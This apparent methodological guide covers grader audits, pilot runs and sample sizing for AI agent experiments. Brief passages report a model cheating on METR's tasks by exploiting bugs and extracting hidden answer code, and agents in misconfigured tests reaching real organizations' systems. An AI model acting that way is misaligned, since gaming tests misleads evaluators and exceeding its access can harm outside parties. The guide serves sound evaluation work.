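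The alternative versions, or splits, guard against a lucky division of the data. The developers redrew the line between orderable and unseen designs 30 times for three campaigns and 24 times for a fourth. The other two campaigns have fixed regions, so the developers could only shuffle the catalogue order, which they did 12 times. The released version also had to pass the audit described earlier, in which the no-op agent had to score 0 and the reference 1.

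| Campaign | Reference passes | Strongest strategy that should fail | Its passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclease (more active enzymes) | 26 of 30 | Random selection | 0 of 30 |
| Biosensor (proteins that detect lead) | 29 of 30 | Catalogue tally | 2 of 30 |
| Propylene (catalysts) | 27 of 30 | The original study's search method | 2 of 30 |
| Suzuki (reaction conditions) | 18 of 24 | Factorial slicing | 0 of 24 |
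| Oxygen evolution (catalysts) | 6 of 12 | Space filling | 0 of 12 |
| Coercivity (magnetic alloys) | 12 of 12 | Best fixed composition rule | 0 of 12 |

The catalogue tally is a shortcut that learns nothing from its experiments. It orders experiments on the protein variants with the most changes, then ranks the unseen variants by how many of the original study's favoured positions they alter. It still passed both tests on 2 of 30 splits, within the second criterion's limit of three. On the released split, it reached only 70% of the learning pass mark, so an agent can't use it to pass the published benchmark. But 30 splits is a small sample, and even if they were independent, two passes would be compatible with a true pass rate of up to about 22%.

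The developers also disclose weaknesses in the results. The oxygen-evolution reference passes with only half of the catalogue orderings, six in all, including the released one, because it breaks first-round ties by catalogue position. In the Suzuki campaign, the pass marks depend on which chemical data agents receive at the start. With three other choices of starting data, a strategy that ignores its results or a predictor that orders nothing does about as well as the reference. The coercivity campaign breaks the third criterion by requiring 60% of a perfect discovery score, because the best fixed rule would have passed at 50%.

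The simulations were most useful while the developers were still designing the tasks. In the biosensor study, a model had helped to choose some of the variants in later rounds, and counting each variant's changes ranked them with a score of 0.729, so the developers took the unseen designs from an earlier round. In the coercivity campaign, ordering the 64 alloys nearest to one that the literature recommends found 39 of the best 60, so an agent that remembered one paper would have appeared to discover good alloys. The developers now score the two regions of good alloys separately and give extra weight to the one the agent covered less well.

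This was a lot of work for a main run of 180 trials across ten agents, which cost about $560 in total. By the rule for a single gate, a study of that size can't justify much calibration. A benchmark can justify more because every later user relies on the same pass marks, and the developers also plan a version with a physical laboratory, where experiments will be expensive. A team with a smaller project could write just one or two simple strategies, such as a coding solution that memorizes the visible examples or a customer-service agent that refuses every request.

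Terminal-Bench adds an agent that looks for ways to cheat, according to *Autonomous Science Bench*. Such an agent can find shortcuts that the developers never thought of, but it needs its own rollouts.

### Rescoring old transcripts

Stored transcripts contain the messy behaviour that hand-written cases lack. A researcher can run the current grader over them and compare the new scores with the old ones. If the scores differ, either someone has changed the grader or the grader depends on something outside the transcript, such as a live web page.

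It also helps to count the transcripts that couldn't be scored fairly. Liu and colleagues found that usage quotas had interrupted 132 of 171 stored attempts on the WebMall benchmark. A success rate from those attempts would mostly reflect the quotas. Their remedy is to record "unknown" and "not run" as separate outcomes, so that neither is counted as a failure or a pass.

Transcripts of failed attempts are often the most informative. After its first audit, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then applied a similar audit to it. An automated filter used the instructions, the tests and models' earlier attempts to flag 286 tasks as suspicious. Investigator agents examined each flagged task in its code repository, and a researcher made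 the final decision, judging 200 tasks to be broken. Five engineers per task separately reviewed the same 286 and judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of all the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

That 30% may be too low, since nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag. The best model passed 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% are broken, at least one in eight of its passes came from a broken task, even if it solved every sound one. Some of the broken tasks have tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. A faulty grader can therefore raise scores as well as lower them, so a high score is no evidence that the grader works.

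Reproducing a published score doesn't show that the tests are correct either, because two teams that use the same faulty tests can get the same wrong score. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety tested its own set-up by reproducing OpenAI's reported results for GPT-5.4. This is a good check of the harness, although it needs rollouts.

Old transcripts can also show how much a result depends on a scoring rule. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, encountered this dependence in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task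 forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting the cheating attempts as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours, and discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. All three estimates came from the same set of rollouts, and the highest was more than 23 times the lowest.

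Discarding attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The suite already had few long tasks, with only five of its 228 meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust. It instead judged the model's capability from other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and from the long-term trend.

A team with old transcripts can score them under every rule it considers defensible. If the conclusion changes with the rule, the team should choose the rule or repair the tasks before the main run. This works only if the old agents behaved like the new one. For example, transcripts from a model that rarely cheats would have made METR's choice of rule look unimportant.

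### Planting defects

Old transcripts won't contain every fault a team is worried about, but the team can add faults itself. It takes an answer that should pass, inserts one defect and scores it again. The defect could be a missing condition or a reversed inequality in a coding task, or a refund to the wrong account in a customer-service task. Software engineers use the same technique, called mutation testing, to check whether their tests detect bugs.

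Planted defects are particularly good at exposing tests that check too little. In SWE-Bench Pro, engineers named this as the most common problem for 9.4% of tasks, compared with 4.1% in OpenAI's agent-based review, so the problem seems easy to miss. Removing one part of the reference solution and rerunning the tests would catch some of these cases automatically.

Harmless changes can also test the grader. Renaming a function or rewording the agent's closing message should not change the score. The tests that require `get_annotation` would fail this check. A team can also damage the record of a rollout, for example by scripting a conversation that ends without a stop signal. The software should report that conversation as unscored, but in the HAL case it would have stored a zero.

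Catching a handful of planted defects is weak evidence that a grader is reliable. If the grader misses a share m of defects, it will catch all of n independent ones with probability (1−m)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a 95% upper confidence limit on m. A grader that catches 10 out of 10 could still miss 26% of defects, and one that catches 20 out of 20 could miss 14%. It takes 59 catches without a miss to bring the limit down to 5%. The limit applies only to defects like the planted ones, so it helps if someone other than the grader's developer plants them.

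### Comparing data with itself

Researchers can also check the statistical analysis by splitting one agent's existing scores into two random halves and comparing them as if they came from different agents. Any difference between the halves is due to chance, so a test at the 5% level should give a significant result in about 5% of random splits. A computer can run a thousand splits in seconds.

If far more than 5% of splits give a significant difference, the analysis is underestimating the noise, often because it treats repeated rollouts of one task as independent. Suppose an agent attempts 50 tasks ten times each, and always or never solves each task. The 500 rollouts then contain only 50 independent results. If the researcher puts 25 tasks in each half but analyses them as 250 independent rollouts per half, the standard error is too small by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. More than half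 of the random splits will then show a significant difference.

The split should match the planned experiment. If two agents will attempt the same tasks, each half should contain one rollout of each task. Comparing the halves also shows how often outcomes change by chance. Liu and colleagues report that a median of 13% of hard tasks switched between pass and fail when the coding agents that Liu and Han compared were rerun unchanged.

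A split-half test doesn't check whether the scores are right. A grader that gives every rollout a zero would pass, because the two halves would always match.

### Checking an LLM judge

An LLM judge needs the same checks as any other grader, plus a comparison of its verdicts with those of human scorers. The usual measure is the percentage of cases where the judge and the humans agree, but this can be badly misleading when most cases have the same answer.

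Suppose people score 30 rollouts and pass 27 of them. A judge that passes everything agrees with them 90% of the time, although it has never detected a failure. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if the judge gave the same numbers of passes and fails at random. People pass 90% of the rollouts and the judge passes 100%, so they would agree on a pass 0.9 × 1 = 90% of the time by chance. They would never agree on a fail, because the judge doesn't give any. The expected agreement is therefore 0.9, the same as the observed agreement, so kappa is 0.

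A second judge detects two of the three failures and wrongly fails one good rollout. Its agreement is 28 out of 30, or 93%, only slightly above the first judge's 90%. But the agreement expected by chance is now 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is about 0.63.

With only three failures in the sample, kappa is very unstable. If the second judge had detected one failure instead of two, its kappa would have dropped to 0.35. A team should include more failures than would turn up naturally, perhaps 15 in a sample of 30. Kappa depends on the mix of cases, so a value from a balanced sample doesn't carry over to the main run. The team should also report the share of good rollouts the judge fails and the share of bad ones it passes. These rates carry over more easily and show whether the judge is too strict or too lenient.

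A judge can agree with people on most cases and still distort a comparison if its errors favour one agent, for instance because the judge overrates long answers. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, studied this problem using 4,961 chatbot prompts and five versions of a system, one of them deliberately unhelpful. They treated a second, more expensive set of labels as the truth. In 50 repetitions, none of the 95% confidence intervals based on raw judge scores contained the true average.

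This kind of confidence interval accounts for random variation but not for a judge that is consistently wrong, so more data only narrows the interval around the wrong value.

Landesberg and Narayan correct the scores using a small labelled sample. They fit a function f that converts the judge's score S into an estimate of the true label Y. Then they apply it to all n responses and correct the average using the m labelled ones:

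estimate = (1/n) Σ f(Sᵢ) + (1/m) Σ (Yⱼ − f₋ⱼ(Sⱼ))

The second term is the average error on the labelled responses, where f₋ⱼ is the function fitted without response j. If the true labels are 0.05 lower than the converted scores on average, the estimate falls by 0.05. The confidence interval comes from repeating the whole procedure, including fitting f, on resampled data. These intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time.

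The method ranked pairs of systems correctly 99% of the time with labels for 5% of the data, or about 248 of the 4,961 prompts. Those labels came from GPT-5 rather than people, so the study doesn't establish how many human labels a team would need. Two language models may share biases that people don't have, which would make the correction look easier than it is. The study also used chatbot responses, which are much shorter and simpler than agent rollouts.

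The paper's most useful lesson for agent experiments is that a correction fitted on one system may not hold for another. Landesberg and Narayan fitted the correction on one system, then used a small labelled sample from each of the others to test whether the average error was still zero. It was for three of them, but the unhelpful system's true labels averaged 0.31 lower than its corrected scores, so they refused to report an absolute score for it. A team that has validated its judge on one scaffold should have people score some rollouts from every other scaffold in the comparison.

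## Running a small pilot of agent rollouts

Even with a working grader and sound tasks, an experiment can fail because of how the agent behaves. The agent may ignore the output format, never encounter the situation under study, or fail every task. Researchers can discover these problems only by running the agent, so the next step is a pilot.

Some parts of the pilot need a few rollouts from every arm (one of the conditions that the main run compares), because a fault may affect only one arm. Other parts need rollouts only from the untreated arm. In both cases, researchers should check logs and failure counts but not compare the arms' scores, because that would turn the pilot into a small, noisy version of the main run.

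Researchers also have to decide what to do with the pilot data. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) ran an engineering pilot of about 130 cases per configuration, roughly 5% of the study, only to test the software, and discarded the data before the analysis. A separate set of exploratory runs shaped the study's hypotheses, and the paper acknowledges that this makes the later results less impressive as predictions. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) asks researchers to disclose such exploratory work, including how many prompts and which models they tried. A researcher who tried fifteen prompts may have kept the one that happened to produce the expected pattern.

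### Isolation before the first rollout

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that agents in misconfigured tests had reached the systems of real organizations that year. Researchers should therefore confirm that the pilot's environment is isolated before starting it.

The team can test isolation without a model by running a short script in the test environment that tries to contact an outside address the team controls. The attempt should fail and appear in the log. If the attempt isn't logged, the team can't trust the log to reveal an agent doing the same thing. The team should also confirm that all accounts, keys and payment details are dummies and that one person can stop every rollout at once. If the agent needs some internet access, the team can list the permitted sites and test that others are blocked. Someone should then watch the first few rollouts as they happen.

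The cost rule for gates doesn't cover this check, because a failure could harm people who have nothing to do with the experiment. For the same reason, a single connection to an unapproved system should stop the pilot. The team should repeat the check whenever it changes the harness, the tools or the network settings, since any of these can undo the isolation.

For agents that control physical devices, isolation includes choosing devices that can fail safely. *SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied whether smart-home actions that succeed in simulation also succeed in a real home. A heater left on by mistake is dangerous, so the researchers used approved lights and isolated stand-ins, where the same kind of failure does no damage.

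### Output format and delivery of the condition

An agent can do the work and still lose credit for reporting it in the wrong format. Kapoor and colleagues describe a scaffold that instructed models to return an answer even when abstaining, but to set a separate field to "false". Some models returned their explanation for abstaining as the answer, which lowered their scores.

Format failures distort a comparison most when their rates differ between agents. If two agents can each solve half the tasks, but one breaks the format in 2% of its rollouts and the other in 12%, their measured success rates will be 49% and 44%, a five-point difference unrelated to the skill under study. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026), a study of agents that hand work to one another, therefore limits format failures in each arm of its pilot as well as overall.

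The pilot should also show that the condition being varied reaches the agent. If the harness never adds stored memories to the prompt, a study of memory will seem to find that memory doesn't help. When the condition is part of the prompt, a researcher can save the exact text the model receives for the same task in two arms and check that the two versions differ only where they should.

Changes in the middle of a rollout are harder to verify. *EnvOS* (2026) tests computer-use agents while the situation around them changes. The harness can serve the wrong version of the task, trigger the change at the wrong moment, fail to record it, or display a notice without sending the agent the image that contains it. The researchers exclude these rollouts and run replacements. But if a notice arrives by email and the agent never opens it, the rollout counts. The harness delivered the notice in that case,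 so replacing the rollout would remove a real agent failure from the results.

### Enough events to measure

Many experiments depend on an event that researchers can't produce on demand. For example, a study of how agents recover from mistakes needs mistakes, and if they are rare, even thousands of rollouts may contain too few.

*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a pilot with an agent from a different vendor in which none of 120 episodes showed a type of failure called collapse. The researchers dropped that arm under a rule they had set in advance. The 95% upper limit on the true collapse rate was about 2.5%, so another 1,000 episodes would probably have produced fewer than 25 collapses. Dropping the arm saved half the cost of that experiment but left open whether its result holds for an independent model. Another part of the study called for 200 collapsed episodes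 from an archive that held only 106, a shortfall the researchers would have found by counting them first.

*ERRAND*, the study of agent memory, has a more complete set of event checks. Its agent works for 2,000 steps in a simulated world. It starts with a briefing of 26 accurate facts, such as which paths are open, but the world changes without notice. The study compares ways to decide which facts the agent should recheck. The agent gets orders to go somewhere or fetch something. The experiment has two tiers, and in the high tier the agent is sent more often to out-of-the-way places, where it is less likely to notice a change by chance.

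Before testing any method, the researchers ran the agent with no rechecking, three times in the high tier and five times in the base tier. *ERRAND* lists five gates and reports six average readings. It labels the readings only with codes, so this table takes their names from the list of gates, in order. It never defines the code B4b′, which appears from its number to be a second part of the fourth gate. The last column gives what a failure would have meant, inferred from the experiment's design.

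| Gate | Threshold | High tier | Base tier | Meaning of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct facts in use | at least 12 | 23.3 | 22.2 | The results would depend on a handful of facts |
| Encounters with outdated facts | at least 30 | 69.7 | 77.0 | Rechecking would have little to fix |
| How long a change lasts (probably in steps) | at least 150 | 199 | 202 | Facts would become true again before a recheck could pay off |
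| Compliance with orders | at least 75% | 85.4% | 85.6% | The agent's own wandering, not the design, would decide which facts it needs |
| B4b′ (undefined) | at least 2 | 4.7 | 5.4 | Unclear |
| Matched pairs | at least 8 | 16.0 | 19.8 | There would be too few like-for-like comparisons between methods |

Both tiers passed every gate, but the high tier passed the one for matched pairs narrowly. Its average across three runs was only 1.1 standard deviations above the threshold, with a standard deviation of 7.2 pairs. The minimum of 30 outdated encounters matches a rule in the study's analysis plan to report "not available" instead of a success rate when there are fewer than 30.

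The same runs showed how much the agent could gain from rechecking facts. It succeeded on 85.8% of the steps that relied on a fact that was still true, and on 6.3% of those where the fact had changed. The eight calibration runs were only about 3% of the study's total of more than 260 runs of this length.

The calibration pilot also exposed a design flaw. The agent never used some facts about distant objects because no order required it to pick those objects up, so no method of rechecking those facts could have made a difference. Adding orders to fetch objects raised use from zero to 4.26 times per order in one group of these facts, but only to 0.17 in another. The second group was still used only about once in every five runs of the main experiment, and the paper's breakdown of matched pairs leaves it out. An overall count can therefore meet its minimum while one group has almost no cases.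 If a team plans to report results for separate groups, each group needs its own minimum.

*ERRAND* also warns against gates that the method being tested can influence. A good rechecking method reduces how often the agent encounters outdated facts, so a gate that counted these encounters in a treated arm could fail because the method worked. Counting them in the untreated arm avoids this.

### Room to move in both directions

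*Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) presents a calibration procedure for simulated societies in which language models play the people. The method, RePair, tests whether a rule of individual behaviour produces a collective result, for example whether a preference for similar neighbours leads to a segregated neighbourhood.

The researchers first build a baseline world without any such rule. Before running it, they write down which settings they may adjust, in what order, and what the world must be able to do. They then vary one setting at a time, check every run automatically and read the records by hand. They never remove or relax a check, and if they find a fault that the automatic checks missed, they add a new check, fix the fault and rerun the affected simulations.

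A setting qualifies if the necessary behaviour occurs and the outcome has room to rise and fall. The researchers don't test any candidate rules at this stage, so they can't choose a world that favours one. They also don't require the baseline to show the pattern they are studying. When several settings qualify, they choose the simplest. Once they have chosen every setting, they freeze the world.

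In the segregation example, each agent plays a household on a block of 32 homes in mid-century America. The simulation covers twenty half-year periods, and the outcome is the departure rate of white households minus that of Black households. When households could take as many actions as they liked in each period, they spent their time on conversation and routine, and decisions to move appeared in only one of six baseline runs. Such decisions appeared in all six when each household had to choose one action per period. With unlimited actions, a rule about moving would probably have looked ineffective because hardly anyone moved.

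The researchers also found from the records that the software had not carried out some households' decisions to move. They added a check for this, fixed the software and repeated the affected runs. Calibration took three rounds before the chosen settings passed every check, including one that required a minimum average of about seven departures per run.

That minimum is an indirect test because it counts moves, not changes in the gap between the two groups. But the gap did change in both directions. It was 2.4 percentage points in the later baseline runs. The rule with the largest effect widened it by 4.3 points, and another rule narrowed it by 1.7.

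A baseline can leave much more room for an effect in one direction than in the other. In a second simulated world, participants decided how much money to put into a shared project. When they were told to maximize earnings, contributions were near zero, so no rule could have reduced them much further. With a neutral instruction, participants contributed in 84.8% of their decisions. A rule could then lower that rate by up to 84.8 percentage points but raise it by no more than 15.2. The strongest positive rule raised it by 12.0 points, close enough to the limit that the result may understate the rule's effect.

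The procedure limits how far the results apply. Liu and colleagues also screened models by whether they produced a usable baseline. Only four of twelve passed in the segregation world, so the findings there cover only those four models.

A study of ordinary agent tasks can apply the same idea by checking that the untreated agent solves some tasks and fails others. If the study tests whether a change causes failures, the untreated agent needs to succeed most of the time. For one set of tests, *EnvOS* doesn't report a comparison as a headline result if the control arm succeeds in fewer than six of eight rollouts.

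A team that finds too little headroom can choose easier or harder tasks, but it shouldn't drop a task after two or three failures. An agent that solves a task 30% of the time will still fail its first three attempts in about a third of cases.

### Failures for trivial reasons

When an agent scores near zero, the task may be too hard, or a trivial obstacle may be blocking the agent. Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, and an elicitation check is a search for obstacles that prevent this.

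METR's guidelines from 2024 divide failures into three kinds. "Spurious" failures, such as the software cutting off the instructions or the agent waiting for a confirmation that never comes, have an easy fix that works on almost any task. "Real" failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult concept, have no obvious fix. "Tradeoffs" have a fix that helps on some tasks and hurts on others. For example, checking fewer steps may keep an agent within its budget but lead to more mistakes.

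The guidelines also suggest that an obstacle in an agent's behaviour is trivial if an attentive person without special knowledge of the task can spot and correct it, and if the agent keeps erring in the same direction. Frequent failures on easy tasks are another warning sign. METR called its recommendations informed guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation. The guidelines use GPT-4 as the reference model, so some of the typical failures they list may be rare in current agents.

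In more recent studies, language models often read the logs first. Kapoor and colleagues had a model flag rollouts according to a written rubric, then examined a sample of the flagged logs by hand to check the flags. *UserSWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents that talk with simulated users, has an audit agent apply a 13-item checklist. The researchers reject a score only if the flagged behaviour changed the final verdict.

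Changing one part of the set-up can also show where a failure comes from. In the smart-home study, one agent alternated between reasoning and using tools. It took the expected action in only 23 of 32 physical trials, and a second session failed on the same trials. The study required at least 80% of trials to be usable, so Zhan and colleagues rejected both sessions. In later simulated tests, they ran the same agent loop with a different model from a different provider. The share of matching actions, which had been between 52% and 88%, rose to 100%. The loop therefore wasn't the obstacle, but the test can't separate the effect of the model from that of the provider's software, because both changed at once.

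METR's guidelines are meant to estimate how capable a model could be, so they recommend fixing every trivial failure. In a comparison, each fix should also apply to every arm. If a team spends a week improving the prompt for its own method and leaves the rival's prompt alone, the main run will partly measure the effect of those prompt improvements.

Elicitation can also conflict with isolation. A sandbox is a closed environment that limits what a program can reach, and the 2024 guidelines count one that is stricter than intended as a trivial failure to be fixed. That is reasonable if the restriction is a mistake, but a researcher who wants an agent to succeed has a motive to see restrictions as mistakes. Someone else should approve any loosening of the sandbox, and the team should then repeat the isolation test.

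### Time and cost

A pilot gives a much better estimate of the budget than a guess based on the number of tasks. The team should record each rollout's time, model calls and cost separately for each arm. In *ERRAND*, for example, rechecking facts on a fixed schedule took 1.53 model calls per step, while the study's own method took 1.10. A budget based only on the study's own method would have allowed too few calls for the fixed-schedule arm.

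A few very long rollouts may account for much of the total cost, and a small pilot can easily miss them. A pilot of ten rollouts has a 60% chance of including none of the most expensive 5%. Limiting the length of each rollout caps its cost, but a tight limit also cuts off some rollouts that would have succeeded if allowed to continue, so the pilot should record how many reach the limit.

Speed can also change with scale, since rollouts that run smoothly one at a time may stall when hundreds share a provider account. At least a short part of the pilot should therefore use as many simultaneous rollouts as the main run will. *Signed but Not Safe* uses the speed of its pilot to choose a main run that fits within 20 hours. Pilot scores can also give a rough first estimate of variance.

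### Checks to repeat during the main run

Some conditions can change after the pilot passes. The smart-home study is a good example because its instrument included a camera. In a typical trial, the agent switched off a light, and the camera recorded whether the light had gone out by a set time.

In the pilot, the researchers built a predictor of failures from 40 calibration trials and held out another 30 to test it. In the held-out trials, the simulator approved all five attempts to switch the light off within a tenth of a second, but the camera still showed the light on each time. All 30 trials passed once the light had time to settle. The camera provided usable evidence throughout.

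The researchers lost the first pilot session because the camera's exposure drifted. Two early calibration sessions then failed preregistered checks. At dusk, the camera couldn't separate one light from another, and at midday, the contrast between on and off was too weak. Later sessions with live agents had similar problems, including some caused by direct sunlight and by infrared in full darkness. A pilot on a single evening would have shown little about how the camera performed at noon.

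The researchers could detect these faults because the camera had to pass a test in every session. Brightness had to differ between on and off by at least 10 units and by at least 20 times the normal variation between frames. A session also needed complete records for at least 95% of its trials. For a later round, the researchers controlled the light with curtains, and all eight sessions passed.

During an experiment, a provider may update a model, a website may change its layout, or an account may run out of quota. A team can check for such changes by running a few known cases at the start of each batch of rollouts. At the end of the batch, it can check for format failures and confirm that the agents received the intended condition. If a check fails, only the rollouts since the last successful check are in doubt.

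Researchers can also check the finished data. *RITE* (2026), which studies how shopping agents cope with silent tool errors, excluded 201 rollouts whose records contained a message that a tool had failed to run, treating these messages as faults in the environment. In other studies, an agent's own badly formed requests might cause such messages, and excluding those rollouts would make a careless agent look better. Comparing the number of exclusions in each arm would help reveal this bias.

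Automated checks only find faults that someone has thought of. *UserSWE* therefore reviews rollouts by hand after every batch and adds a rule for each new kind of failure, which takes about one working day per batch. Larger batches would mean fewer review days, but a new fault would spoil more rollouts before anyone noticed it.

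## Using the pilot to size the main run

Once a pilot has shown that the agents and the software work, the team must decide how many rollouts to run. The calculation is free, and a pilot can supply some of the numbers for it, but not the size of the effect to look for.

### How many rollouts a comparison needs

Suppose a team wants to know whether a change to an agent raises its success rate. The significance level is the chance of declaring a difference when there is none, and power is the chance of detecting a true difference of a given size. Researchers usually set the significance level at 5% and aim for 80% power. The smallest detectable effect is the smallest true difference that the experiment will detect with that power.

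If every rollout is independent, the number needed in each arm is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂)] / (p₁−p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The values z₁ and z₂ come from the normal distribution. They are 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level and 0.84 for 80% power, so the squared sum is about 7.85. To tell 50% from 60%, the bracket is 0.25 + 0.24 = 0.49, and n is 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385. The two arms together need 770 rollouts.

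The sum of the z values, 2.80, is also the smallest detectable effect measured in standard errors, according to Schiff, Schiff and Bueno's *10 Things to Know About Pilot Studies*. The standard error measures how much the observed difference varies by chance. If the true difference is 1.96 standard errors, half of all experiments will give a significant result. Another 0.84 standard errors raises that to 80%.

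The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of rollouts, so detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many rollouts. The costs in this table assume $1.50 per rollout, roughly the price of one attempt at a SWE-bench task.

| Difference from a 50% success rate | Rollouts per arm | Cost of both arms |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 91 | about $270 |
| 10 points | 385 | about $1,200 |
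| 5 points | 1,562 | about $4,700 |
| 2 points | about 9,800 | about $29,000 |
| 1 point | about 39,200 | about $118,000 |

### Running both arms on the same tasks

These figures assume that each arm gets its own random sample of tasks. Most agent experiments instead use a paired design, in which both arms use the same tasks. A hard task then lowers both scores, so its effect largely cancels out of the difference.

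With one rollout per arm on each task, only the tasks where the arms disagree show which is better. If the new agent alone solves a share b of the tasks and the old agent alone solves a share c, the number of tasks needed is about

n = 7.85 × [b + c − (b−c)²] / (b−c)²

If two agents with success rates of 50% and 60% had unrelated outcomes, they would disagree on half the tasks, and this formula would give 385 again. If they disagree on only 20% of tasks, with the new agent alone succeeding on 15% and the old one alone on 5%, about 150 tasks are enough. The usual significance test for such data is McNemar's, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists for paired pass/fail results.

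A pilot can estimate how often the arms disagree. A script can count the disagreements without revealing which arm won them, so the team still doesn't see the effect.

Some comparisons can share runs as well as tasks. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) compares rules for deciding when a coding agent should stop, and it can apply every rule to the same recorded runs. On 178 tasks with two runs each, the standard error was 0.40 percentage points for one such comparison, against 1.61 for two agents that ran separately. By the paper's estimate, detecting a one-point change takes 221 tasks with shared runs and 4,735 with separate ones. The second figure looks too high, since a standard error of 1.61 implies about 3,600 tasks, but sharing runs still greatly reduces the number needed. Runs can be shared when comparing stopping rules or graders, but not when testing a new prompt or tool, because these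 change what the agent does.

### How much identical runs differ

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much an agent's score varies across repeated runs of the same setup. They ran three models on SWE-bench Verified, each with two scaffolds and two temperature settings. (Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its next word, and at 0 it should always choose the most likely one.) Each of the 12 configurations attempted all 500 tasks ten times, for a total of 60,000 rollouts.

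Within a configuration, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviation ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. A team that ran two agents once each could easily see a three-point improvement where none existed.

Setting the temperature to 0 didn't help, because rounding and the way servers batch requests still cause small differences. On one task, two runs produced identical text for the first 93 tokens (words or parts of words). Then one run searched a single file and the other searched a whole directory, and only the run that searched the directory solved the task. The standard deviation was never lower at temperature 0 than at the recommended setting. One agent's success rate also fell from 31.4% to 20.4%, so a team that lowers the temperature to run fewer repeats may test a worse agent.

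The number of runs per agent follows from the standard deviation σ and the difference Δ:

n = 2 × (2.80 × σ / Δ)²

With σ at 1.5 points, an agent needs about 9 runs to detect a difference of 2 points and 36 to detect a difference of 1 point. This is the same fourfold rise as before, although the paper's captions describe the growth as exponential. The formula assumes σ is known, so a team that estimates it from the same runs should plan on about 10 runs instead of 9 to detect the 2-point difference.

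Each run is a full pass over 500 tasks, so 36 runs per agent is 18,000 rollouts. Shi and colleagues reported a cost of $715 to $935 per run. At that price, comparing two agents would cost $13,000 to $17,000 for a 2-point difference and $51,000 to $67,000 for a 1-point difference.

### Repeating tasks or adding new ones

The 18,000 rollouts are fewer than half of the 39,200 in the table because the tasks stay the same from run to run. One of the agents solved 34.4% of the tasks on average. If its 500 rollouts per run had been independent draws from a large pool of tasks, its scores would have had a standard deviation of 2.1 points. The observed standard deviation was 1.5 points, which means half the variance. The other half would have come from differences in difficulty between tasks, which don't change when the agent repeats the same tasks.

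The saving therefore applies only to a claim about those 500 tasks. For a claim about coding tasks in general, the choice of tasks is itself a source of chance, and repeating a task doesn't reduce it. If ρ is the correlation between two runs of the same task, m runs are worth

m / (1 + (m−1)ρ)

independent rollouts. The split in the variance above puts ρ at about 0.5. Ten runs of one task are then worth 1.8 independent rollouts, and no number of repeats is worth more than 2. An experiment with separate tasks in each arm and ten runs per task would need about 212 tasks per arm, or 2,120 rollouts, to match 385 tasks with one run each. If new tasks are available, they are usually a better purchase than repeats.

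Repeating runs makes sense when the question is about one task. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compares coding agents this way and estimates that detecting a model upgrade takes about 21 runs of each version, while telling the agents apart takes 39 to 113. According to the paper, designs with many tasks and few attempts suit a different question.

### What a pilot can estimate

A pilot is useful for estimating how often paired arms disagree, how strongly repeated runs correlate, and how much scores such as cost or completion time vary. It adds little to what a team already knows about the variance of a pass/fail score, which is p(1−p) for a success rate p and stays between 0.21 and 0.25 for any rate from 30% to 70%.

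These estimates are rough. With 20 independent and roughly normal observations, the upper 95% confidence limit for the true variance is about 2.1 times the estimate. The required sample size is proportional to the variance, so the main run may need 2.1 times as many rollouts as the pilot suggests. If it does need that many and the team runs only the suggested number, the power will be about 48% instead of 80%.

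A smaller pilot estimates variance less precisely. With 12 observations, the factor rises from 2.1 to 2.9. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* describes a widely cited rule of 12 participants per group, which is based on how precisely a pilot can estimate variance.

Pilot variances can also show how to divide rollouts between arms, since a noisier arm needs more. *When and How to Pilot* (2026) examined 10,905 registered economics trials and found 991 that reported a pilot, but only 24 that used pilot evidence to set the chance of assignment to each arm. Agent researchers have little reason to use unequal division for pass/fail scores. With success rates of 50% and 80% in the two arms, the best division needs only about 1% fewer rollouts than an equal one.

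### Why the effect size should come from elsewhere

In 2006, Kraemer and colleagues warned clinical researchers against using the difference observed in a pilot to calculate the sample size for the main study. They argued that this tends to make researchers abandon worthwhile studies and run others with too little power. In an agent experiment, the same practice would be calculating how many rollouts are needed to detect the difference observed in the pilot.

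Both errors can arise when comparing two agents. Suppose their true success rates are 50% and 60%, and the pilot has 20 rollouts per agent. The standard error of the difference is about 16 points. In roughly three pilots out of ten, the better agent will tie or do worse, and the team may give up. In another three out of ten, it will lead by 20 points or more. A team that plans for a 20-point difference will run 91 rollouts per agent, which gives only a 28% chance of detecting the true difference of 10 points.

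Teams are also more likely to continue after an encouraging pilot, so the pilot estimates used to size main runs will tend to be too high. *A tutorial on pilot studies* warns that this risk is greatest when researchers run the pilot to see whether a treatment effect is likely.

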